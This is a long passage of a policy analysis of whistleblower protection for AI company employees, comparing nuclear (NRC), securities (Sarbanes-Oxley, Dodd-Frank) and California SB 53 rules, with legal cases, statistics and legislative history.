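Suppose a guard notices that intruders could cross part of the fence without appearing on any camera. If she calls the hotline, the person who answers reminds her how to send protected information and, if necessary, arranges a more secure way to send it. The NRC can then learn exactly where the gap is without her describing it over an open telephone line.

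The NRC is more guarded in what it tells her afterwards:

- If the weakness might exist across the industry, she gets few details of how the agency evaluated it.
- If it is serious but confined to her plant, she learns whether the review found any problem, but not whether that problem was the one she reported. The NRC will discuss the specifics if it can confirm that she still works in the guard force and normally has access to such information.
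- If it is minor, she learns whether she was right and what the NRC did to check, but not what the plant did to compensate.

She hears nothing in the last two cases until any necessary temporary protections are in place.

This arrangement undermines the claim that an employee cannot report a danger without exposing secrets to rivals or foreign governments. An official could receive an AI company's test results under the same kind of rules that the NRC applies to proprietary data. Prompts that defeat a model's safeguards could get the stricter treatment that the NRC gives to security weaknesses such as a gap in a fence. The NRC's rules do not prove that its files are safe from spies, and an AI office would need secure systems and staff with security clearances before it could handle reports this way.

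But secrecy can leave a guard with only a vague reply, so she cannot tell whether the agency fixed the problem or ignored it. If she suspects it was ignored, she cannot go public as Galatis did, because publishing the details could be a crime and would help an attacker. She could still go to the NRC's inspector general, who investigates misconduct by NRC staff. A confidential channel for AI would need a similar second recipient, because its users would also have little chance of appealing to the public.

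### How far the comparison with AI holds

A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, and Millstone showed that losing permission to operate can harm an operator far more than any fine. American AI developers need no federal licence to train or release a model. Congress could still let an agency fine them for retaliation and ban the managers responsible, but TVA's long period without a penalty suggests that fines alone would be a weaker deterrent.

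Detailed rules also make a nuclear worker's report easier to write and to check. Galatis could compare 65 hours with 250. The engineer in the hospital example has no such numbers to cite. Her warning also might not qualify for protection under a law copied from section 211, because section 211, like the aviation law, mainly protects reports of violations.

The NRC also has its own experts on site, typically two inspectors at each nuclear plant, who can check a reported problem in person. No American agency has staff inside AI companies, and even California has no equivalent of the NRC. But a similar office for AI might not need to be large, since the whole nuclear industry produces fewer than 300 allegations a year.

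The NRC is losing expertise. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (Nilsen, 2026) describes an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40%, without cutting the inspectors stationed at plants. The commission has since decided to hold a major engineering inspection every three years, although its staff had proposed one a year, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

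The NRC's independence is also in doubt. President Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025, and Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, told ProPublica for *DOGE goes nuclear* that the NRC was "no longer an independent regulator". The current chairman, Ho Nieh, insists that its licence reviews remain rigorous. With fewer inspections, the NRC will depend more on workers to report problems, but it will have fewer experienced staff to assess those reports.

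## Finance: from Sarbanes-Oxley to paid tips

An aviation or nuclear worker who wins a retaliation case gets back roughly what she lost. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies much the same remedy, but few of those who brought claims won. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added an award programme that pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties their tips lead to. Neither law mentions AI, but a developer that lies to investors about the safety of its models may be committing securities fraud, which its employees can report under these laws.

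### Why employees rarely won under Sarbanes-Oxley

Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who tell a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress about what they reasonably believe to be securities violations or certain kinds of fraud. The procedure resembles the one for airline staff, with a complaint to OSHA and the contributing-factor test. But employees can move their case to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it within 180 days.

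Advocates had expected a great deal from the law, and one called it "the promised land". For *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Richard Moberly and his assistants coded more than 700 decisions, covering every complaint from the law's first three years that OSHA resolved and every ruling by the Labor Department's judges up to June 2006. Of 491 employees who complained to OSHA, 13 won, 348 lost, 57 settled and 72 withdrew. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that OSHA decided, compared with 9.8% under the aviation law. The judges ruled for 6 of 93 employees.

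Most of the employees who lost never got a decision on whether their employer had retaliated. About two-thirds of those who lost at OSHA, and 95% of those who lost before the judges, did so on legal grounds. Some had missed the filing deadline, which was then 90 days. Others worked for a private subsidiary or contractor of a listed company, or had reported fraud that did not specifically concern shareholders.

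When OSHA did weigh the evidence of retaliation, it sided with the employee in 10.7% of cases. The judges did so in 55.6%, though they weighed the evidence in only about nine cases. Moberly thinks OSHA demanded more proof than the law requires, partly because it lacked the money to investigate properly. A later audit by the Labor Department's inspector general supports him. It covered a year of investigations under Sarbanes-Oxley and two other laws, and found that about 80% lacked at least one essential element, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA's whistleblower program*.

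Results for whistleblowers stayed poor for years. The Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported that the Labor Department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066 by June 2010. As in aviation, settlements may have removed some of the strongest cases from these figures.

Congress and the Supreme Court later removed some of the obstacles. Dodd-Frank doubled the filing deadline to 180 days, covered subsidiaries whose results appear in a listed company's accounts, and stopped employers from forcing these claims into private arbitration. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors. These changes did not produce a surge in complaints. OSHA completed 163 Sarbanes-Oxley cases in fiscal year 2018 and 114 in 2023.

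### Trevor Murray and the contributing-factor test

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted, and later recommended removing him from his post despite a strong recent performance review. UBS fired him about a month after his second complaint. The bank has always said that it cut his job to save money.

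A jury awarded Murray $903,300 in 2020, but the Second Circuit appeals court threw out the verdict because he had not been required to prove that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In February 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*. An employee must prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that the employer was hostile. A manager who likes a whistleblower and fires him only to keep peace with the colleagues he reported is still breaking the law.

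Murray's victory lasted a year, until the Second Circuit ruled against him in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), over one judge's dissent. The trial judge had told jurors that a report is a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The Second Circuit found this too loose and held that the report must actually cause or help cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing a whistleblower. The report has affected how the company handled the firing, but may have played no part in the decision to fire him.

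The ruling cost Murray the award and another $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In November 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear his second appeal (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). More than 13 years after UBS fired him, he would have to go through another trial.

For AI employees, the effect depends partly on where they sue. In his petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), Murray counts eight appeals courts that use the looser definition, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Second Circuit said that none of the cases he cited had approved those words as a jury instruction, so California employees cannot be certain of the easier test. The disputed phrase comes from the aviation law, and the same disagreement would arise under bills for AI workers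 that borrow that law's procedure.

### How Dodd-Frank pays for tips

Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower can receive money even if her employer never punishes her. To qualify, she must voluntarily give the SEC original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the award is between 10% and 30% of the money the agency collects. It comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties, so it does not reduce what defrauded investors get back.

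If the SEC collects $10 million, the whistleblower would normally receive $3 million. Under a rule in force since December 2020, the SEC presumes she should get the maximum of 30 percent if that would be no more than $5 million and nothing counts against her. For larger awards, the agency looks at how important her information was and how much she helped. It can pay her less if she took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. If the company has no money left to collect, she gets nothing.

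A whistleblower can remain anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for her, but she has to identify herself to the SEC before it pays. Silver Law Group (2026) announced a $19.95 million award in June 2026 to a client who had reported a suspected manipulation scheme at a major financial institution. The SEC had not known about the scheme, and its investigation took several years. Lawyers often take these cases for a share of the award, so an employee need not pay in advance. An AI law that only banned retaliation would give lawyers much less reason to take cases on those terms.

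Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation. Employees can win double back pay, have at least six years to sue and don't need to go through OSHA, but the ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had gone to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Dodd-Frank's ban did not protect him.

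The decision gives a cautious employee a reason to contact the SEC before she tells her manager, or at the same time. The award rules partly offset this. The SEC may pay more to someone who used her company's internal reporting system. If she then comes to the agency within 120 days, it treats her tip as if it arrived on the day of her internal report, so she does not lose her place to another tipster. But Dodd-Frank does not protect her from dismissal until she files with the SEC.

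### Fewer enforcement cases under the new SEC

By the middle of 2025 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold. Annual awards vary widely because a few very large cases make up much of the money. The annual figures below come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Tips received | Awards | Enforcement actions |
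|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | about $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | about $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | about $158 million | 348 |

The SEC gives awards to very few people compared with the number of tips it receives. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) counts 47 recipients, and there were 48 in 2025 and 65 in 2026. In 2025 the agency denied awards to 275 people, often because its staff had not used their information. The tip totals overstate how many people report, since the two prolific tipsters of 2024 sent about 12,000 more tips in 2025.

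The programme's terms have barely changed since 2025, but the agency has become less generous. In the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, it denied all 24 claims it decided (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). In May 2026, a federal appeals court ordered it to reconsider one inadequately explained denial (Corso, 2026, *DC Circ. Says SEC Whistleblower Denial Doesn't Pass Muster*). Payments picked up later in the year. Smoak (2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*), writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still calls the agency stingy but sees strong support for the programme within the agency.

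The fall in enforcement matters more for future whistleblowers, because awards come several years after penalties. For 2026, the SEC (2026) reported $1.095 billion in monetary orders. A court in another case had already treated $235 million of that as satisfied. Even if the agency collected all of the remaining $860 million and paid 30% of it to whistleblowers, awards would total $258 million, less than half of the 2023 total. The agency's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that such sums are not the best measure of its work.

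Large companies currently face a particularly low risk of SEC enforcement. Fewer than 7% of the SEC's 235 stand-alone cases in 2026, or at most 16, were against listed companies or their subsidiaries, the lowest share since at least 2013, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The SEC also dropped a 1972 policy that stopped companies from publicly denying the accusations after a settlement, so a whistleblower's employer may now pay a penalty and then tell the press that she was wrong.

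### Contracts that impede a report

An award is of little use to an employee who believes her contract forbids her to contact the SEC. Since 2011, SEC Rule 21F-17 has prohibited contracts that impede such contact, and the SEC can enforce it without finding someone whom the contract silenced. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit papers was based on this rule.

The SEC first enforced the rule over a contract in April 2015. KBR, an engineering company, had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no KBR employee who had kept quiet because of the statement, but KBR still paid $130,000 and rewrote it to say that staff could report to government agencies without permission.

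The rule protects more than employees. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid the record $18 million penalty over settlements with its clients. From 2020 to 2023 it had asked clients who received more than $1,000 from the firm to sign a release, and several hundred did. The release allowed them to answer questions from the SEC but not to contact it on their own initiative. A contract that allows an AI employee to respond to regulators, but not to contact them first, would have the same defect.

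Privately held companies must obey the rule too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, an energy technology company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award. The agreements expressly let them file complaints with the government, but the SEC considered the loss of the award enough to discourage them from doing so.

Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to copy this rule for AI, because existing AI bills would make a silencing clause unenforceable without penalising a company for writing one. One weakness of the model is that the fines are small. KBR's $130,000 fine would be insignificant to a frontier developer, and companies were still using unlawful terms more than a decade after that case. But a fine also comes with an order to correct the contracts and, in many cases, to contact former staff who signed them. That notice may help an employee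 without a lawyer more than the fine does.

### Whether payment brings better information

The best-known evidence that money matters predates Dodd-Frank. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC only 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly.

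The three economists measured the effect of payment by comparing industries. Healthcare companies often bill the government, so an employee who exposes fraud there can sue under the False Claims Act, a federal law that gives her a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in industries where such suits were not generally available. However, the healthcare sample was small, and false billing may be easier for an employee to recognise than misleading accounts.

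In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, using appeals court rulings that made it easier or harder for whistleblowers to win an award in some parts of the country. People filed more lawsuits where the rulings improved their chances. Government lawyers also spent longer investigating these lawsuits, and they joined and settled larger shares of them. If payment had mainly attracted worthless claims, those shares should have fallen.

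In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies already exposed through state laws. They estimated that the act reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud in the first group by 12% to 22% relative to the second. Researchers cannot observe undetected fraud directly, so the estimate depends on how well their statistical measures capture it.

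Government cases over false financial reporting also tend to start sooner and end in larger penalties and longer prison sentences when a whistleblower is involved. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found this in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* by matching employees' allegations to enforcement cases. Some of the difference may arise because serious fraud is more likely to provoke someone to report it.

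Most whistleblowers do not seem to skip internal channels to collect an award, although companies warned before the programme started that they would. In its 2021 report, the SEC stated that more than three-quarters of the insiders who had received awards had first raised their concerns inside the company. This figure covers only successful tipsters, and the Supreme Court's decision in the Somers case has made it riskier to delay going to the SEC. In fiscal year 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for unreasonable delay and none because the claimant had interfered with an internal reporting system.

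Weak tips are a more serious problem. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025, but someone still has to read their submissions. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that, according to whistleblowers' lawyers, AI is now producing a surge of tips. An AI office that wanted to pay for tips would also need penalties to fund the awards, but most dangers that AI employees want to report carry no penalties. Awards suit narrower rules with large fines, such as export controls, for which lawmakers have proposed a similar programme.

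### When a false safety claim is securities fraud

A company commits securities fraud if it knowingly or recklessly misleads investors about something that matters to their decision to buy or sell. A product's safety can matter to that decision. In 2022 Boeing paid the SEC $200 million over its statements about the 737 MAX. After the first crash, it had assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although an internal review had already identified the MCAS software as a safety problem that needed fixing. If an employee's tip had led to that case, her award would have been between $20 million and $60 million.

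The engineer whose tests showed that a model could help attack hospitals could use the same route if her company had told investors that the model passed its safety tests. The trade secret immunity would probably cover her test report, as it would if the company had deceived its customers. A lawyer could submit the report for her anonymously, and Dodd-Frank would protect her if her employer found out and fired her.

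This works even if the developer is private, because private companies also sell shares to investors. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a private start-up that had raised more than $42 million. He had allegedly told investors that AI completed purchases in the company's shopping app, when contractors were doing most of the work by hand. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. These cases concerned claims about what AI could do, but the law applies equally to lies about how dangerous it is.

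The route fails when the company has said little. A statement that it "takes safety seriously" is probably too vague to be fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, though a half-truth can. A developer that publishes detailed test results therefore gives its employees more to report than one that publishes none. Laws that require developers to publish safety information reduce the advantage of staying silent.

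The SEC is also an odd place to send a warning about a dangerous model. Its investigators are mainly lawyers and accountants, and it can punish a company for deceiving investors but cannot order it to fix the model. An investigation that takes years would not stop an attack that may come next month. The engineer could send the same report to an agency that knows about computer security, but Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she had also told the SEC.

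### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies whose securities are registered with the SEC or that must file regular reports with it, so the listing brought Anthropic's American staff under the act. The largest change is for people who report internally.

| | Private developer | Listed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report to a manager that investors are being misled | No Sarbanes-Oxley protection in most cases | Sarbanes-Oxley protection |
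| The same report to the SEC | Dodd-Frank protection and a possible award | Both laws' protection and a possible award |
| Contract that impedes reports to the SEC | Breaks Rule 21F-17 | Breaks Rule 21F-17 |
| Report of a danger about which nobody misled investors | Neither law applies | Neither law applies |

Before Anthropic's listing, an employee who told only her manager about a misleading statement to investors had to rely mainly on California's general whistleblower statute. She now also has a federal claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, with its contributing-factor test. Courts would have to decide whether Sarbanes-Oxley protects someone who complained while the company was private and faced retaliation after the listing.

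A listed company also has to make many more statements that its staff can check. It describes its business and main risks in regular filings, and its chief executive and finance chief personally certify the annual and quarterly reports. If a filing stated that no one had stolen model weights, an engineer who knew of a theft could report the contradiction. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires the company's audit committee, a group of independent directors, to take anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing. A failed safety test would often fall outside that scope.

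Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect contractors' employees. Under the *Lawson* ruling, an outside evaluator's employee who finds that Anthropic has misled shareholders about a model she tested could argue that the act protects her from retaliation by her own employer. Lower courts have tended to read that ruling narrowly, so her argument might fail. Staff outside the United States have weaker protection. In Moberly's study, judges consistently rejected claims from people working abroad. That is also a problem for Google DeepMind's researchers in London, even though Google's parent company has been listed for years.

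A listing also weakens an employer's hold over employees who own shares, because they no longer depend on tender offers and can sell on the stock exchange once any initial restrictions end. An employee can still lose unvested shares if the company dismisses her. If she knows of a serious safety failure, selling shares before it becomes public could be insider trading and would give the company an easy way to attack her motives.

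If a developer warns investors that its models might help attackers and that its safeguards sometimes fail, it has probably not deceived them about that danger, so the engineer may have nothing to report under these laws. She may still have evidence that the company is about to release a model it cannot control, but she would need a law that protects warnings about the danger itself.

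## California's SB 53 and New York's call for tips

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers when they warn of a danger, even if no law has been broken. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, so any employee can report a company that breaks its own plan. Weeks before the bill became law, amendments sharply reduced the number of people who could use its strongest protection. New York relies on an older statute that covers more people, and in September 2026 its attorney general publicly asked AI workers for tips.

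### What employees can report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks and guards its unreleased model weights. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days, and none may make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

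These duties matter to whistleblowers because California's general statute protects any employee who reports a breach of law. Suppose the engineer's company promised in its framework to try to break every new safeguard before release, and her managers skipped that step when adding the weak filter. The statute would protect her if she reported this, whatever her job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that employees can also, for the first time, safely tell the authorities that a company has lied about its framework.

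The act does not set a standard for what a company must promise in its framework, so employees of a company that promises little have less to report. A separate protection partly makes up for this. A "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety can report it, even if the company has obeyed every law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

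A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
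- escape the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's warning about hospital networks might not qualify, because the Institute reads the second item as excluding attacks that a human directs, however large. An attack that shut down several hospitals at once could plausibly injure more than 50 people, but her lawyer would still have to argue that the model worked without real supervision once someone had started it.

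The single-incident rule leaves out other serious dangers. If a model helped dozens of people make chemical weapons and each killed a handful of victims, each incident might fall below the threshold. The act also excludes harm from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that such activity can be deadly, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

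### Where a report can go

A covered employee can take her warning to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin and the Institute both find it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The OES is not on the list, but any employee can report a breach of law to it because it is a government agency. SB 53 does not expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

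Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use to make reports anonymously. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone accused in a report.

Managers may guess who wrote an anonymous report if only a small safety team can use the channel, and the Institute notes that the act does not explicitly forbid them from finding out. Anyone on that team who reports in good faith can use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. A sincere employee with weak grounds could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then fired her.

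SB 53 deals with contracts more directly than earlier California law did. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. OpenAI's old exit papers, which required the company's consent before staff shared confidential information with federal authorities, would probably have broken this rule if the company had given them to a covered employee. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing once a year.

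### What an employee can win

A covered employee who sues for retaliation benefits from the same contributing-factor test and burdens of proof as an airline mechanic. Unlike the mechanic, she can also ask a judge for a temporary order against the company by showing only reasonable cause to believe that it broke the act. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would discourage her colleagues from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order.

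A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework or failing to report an incident, but that penalty does not cover retaliation. The Institute says California's labour commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which it considers far too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

The employee's own lawsuit is a bigger threat to the company. She can recover her legal fees, but SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects litigation over what else she can recover. The Institute assumes she can get damages. She also keeps her rights under other California laws. California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and Luskin thinks this option may serve many AI employees better because SB 53's thresholds don't apply.

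### What stays secret

Developers can remove information from the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The company first decides what to remove, so a dishonest company could label an embarrassing test result a trade secret. An employee who knew what the company had removed could report that it had no good reason to do so.

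Employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor cannot use that law to get a copy. The same exemption covers incident reports and the summaries that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about risks from models they use internally. The attorney general and OES can pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before they do, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

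Employees' names have less protection. Luskin and the Institute criticise SB 53 for not requiring officials to keep employees' names confidential. An older law partly fills this gap for covered employees, who can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains that officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review.

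A covered employee who reveals a trade secret while warning of a danger that breaks no law also cannot rely on the federal immunity from trade secret liability. SB 53 stops her employer from using an NDA to prevent the report, but courts would have to decide whether suing her over the trade secret counts as retaliation.

SB 53 may be most useful against spying when an employee reports weak security. Any employee of a large developer can tell the state that the company guards its model weights less carefully than it promised in its framework. The state may have no other way to find out, because a developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. If Chinese intelligence copied a model and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report it under that rule.

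### How the protection shrank

SB 53 was the second attempt at such a law by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. His first, SB 1047, would have imposed safety rules on AI developers and protected whistleblowers among their employees and contractors. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, supported it partly because of the whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that the bill also covered advisers and board members and would have let them report any risk of serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even when people used them for basic tasks.

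Wiener's new bill started in 2025 as little more than whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition when it considered the bill in April. The sponsors, three advocacy groups, argued that dangerous conduct at an AI company might not break any law. The final act differed from this early version in several ways.

| | March 2025 version | Final act |
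|---|---|---|
| Who can warn of a catastrophe | Any employee | Covered employees |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Cyberattacks that count | Any on that scale | Those with no meaningful human oversight |

The lower casualty figure broadened the act, but the other two changes narrowed it. Under the March version, the engineer could have warned about a large attack on hospitals even if criminals directed it, and whether or not safety was part of her job.

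Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes a later version of the bill that also protected independent contractors and other outside collaborators. Amendments in early September removed these groups and protected warnings about catastrophic risk only if they came from covered employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) notes that outside testers and auditors lost their protection as a result. The committee lists other concessions, including dropping independent audits planned from 2030 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The only remaining hearing was on 11 September, and each side could call two witnesses for two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

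The public record does not show who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. The Senate released letters to its committees but withheld Wiener's correspondence, as the law allowed.

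### The arguments over secrets and competition

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the narrowing to San Francisco Public Press. Gandhi said AI companies had warned Wiener's team that protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information could cause harm, and argued that if too many people qualified, more would use the protection unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously that the companies "want to make sure that their trade secrets are protected".

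That argument has some force for contractors, who may work for several developers and could carry information between them. But the broader bill protected reports only to officials or people inside the company, so contractors who took secrets to a competitor would have been just as liable under it. The remaining risk was that someone would steal the reported secrets from government files.

The companies' main trade associations raised this risk about a different part of the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose SB 53 unless lawmakers changed it. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they warned that criminals or foreign adversaries could get hold of the risk summaries that companies must send to OES. "Without ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the requirements could "unintentionally make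 us less safe". They also wanted companies to be able to withhold trade secrets without justifying each redaction.

They objected to the whistleblower clauses, arguing that California should not rewrite its law for one industry. They wanted protection to depend on whether the employer had broken the law, because researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. Illegality is easier to judge than danger, but their rule would have kept the gap that SB 53 was meant to narrow. They also claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report dangers to public safety, but it covers reports of securities violations and fraud.

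On competition, the associations cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as proof that small companies can build powerful models. They argued that a law aimed at companies with high revenue would impose costs on responsible developers while missing dangerous ones. This is a reasonable criticism of the $500 million revenue threshold, but it has little to do with whistleblowers, because the ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer regardless of revenue.

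Anthropic made the opposite argument about competition, telling the committee that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with each other. A legal duty would hold them all to the same rules. Its letter also praised the whistleblower protections, though by then the bill no longer covered contractors.

Other supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the University of California and Trevi Digital Assets Fund. The Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. Some early supporters later regretted the result. The Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower definition concerning, and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to predict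 enough damage to qualify for protection.

### Whether the right people are covered

The best defence of the narrow definition is that people who work on safety can judge a catastrophic risk better than a salesperson or an office manager, so their reports should be better informed. That matters if the attorney general has few experts to read them. The Institute lists this as an advantage of the act, though it would prefer wider coverage.

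The definition may also cover everyone who works on information security. They are responsible for preventing critical safety incidents, which for this purpose include unauthorised access to model weights that causes a loss of property. A narrower reading would cover only the few people who study catastrophic risks. The Institute thinks most staff whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide. OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026 made the question more pressing.

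Before she reports, an employee has to guess how a court would answer, and that uncertainty may keep her quiet. She also has to estimate casualties. Reasonable cause does not require her to prove that more than 50 people would be hurt, so Rosenberg's remark about a crystal ball overstates the burden. But the Institute knows of no precedent for such a threshold, and a tester who discovers a new way to misuse a model may have no sound basis for an estimate.

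SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, so San Francisco Public Press overstates its case when it reports that the act mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt. Three of the act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but that list determines whose job is covered. AIR21, the aviation law, mainly protects reports of violations, while the newspaper treats it as protecting reports of any safety hazard. The newspaper is right to criticize SB 53 for leaving out contractors, since AIR21 covers them.

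In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Abra Ganz, a researcher, and Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, argue that the act relies too much on individuals. Companies must report harm that has already happened. But according to Ganz and Koch, a company that discovers a new danger in a model it has already released has no duty to report the specifics until harm occurs. A few employees must then decide whether to risk their careers to report it. Ganz and Koch would rather rely on outside evaluators, whose careers don't depend on the company, but a developer can still use an NDA to stop an evaluator from taking its findings to a regulator.

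Even a well-informed report may not lead to action. The attorney general has no clear power to intervene when a company has broken no law, and OES has no clear power to order changes to a model. In an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, though people who answer a whistleblower group's survey may be more sceptical than their colleagues. Still, Ganz and Koch expect SB 53 to force California to acquire expertise, and report that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

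### The first year

The public cannot yet tell how many employees have made reports under SB 53, because those reports are confidential. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish annual figures, combined so that they do not identify employees or reveal trade secrets. If few people have reported, the first annual figures may contain very little detail.

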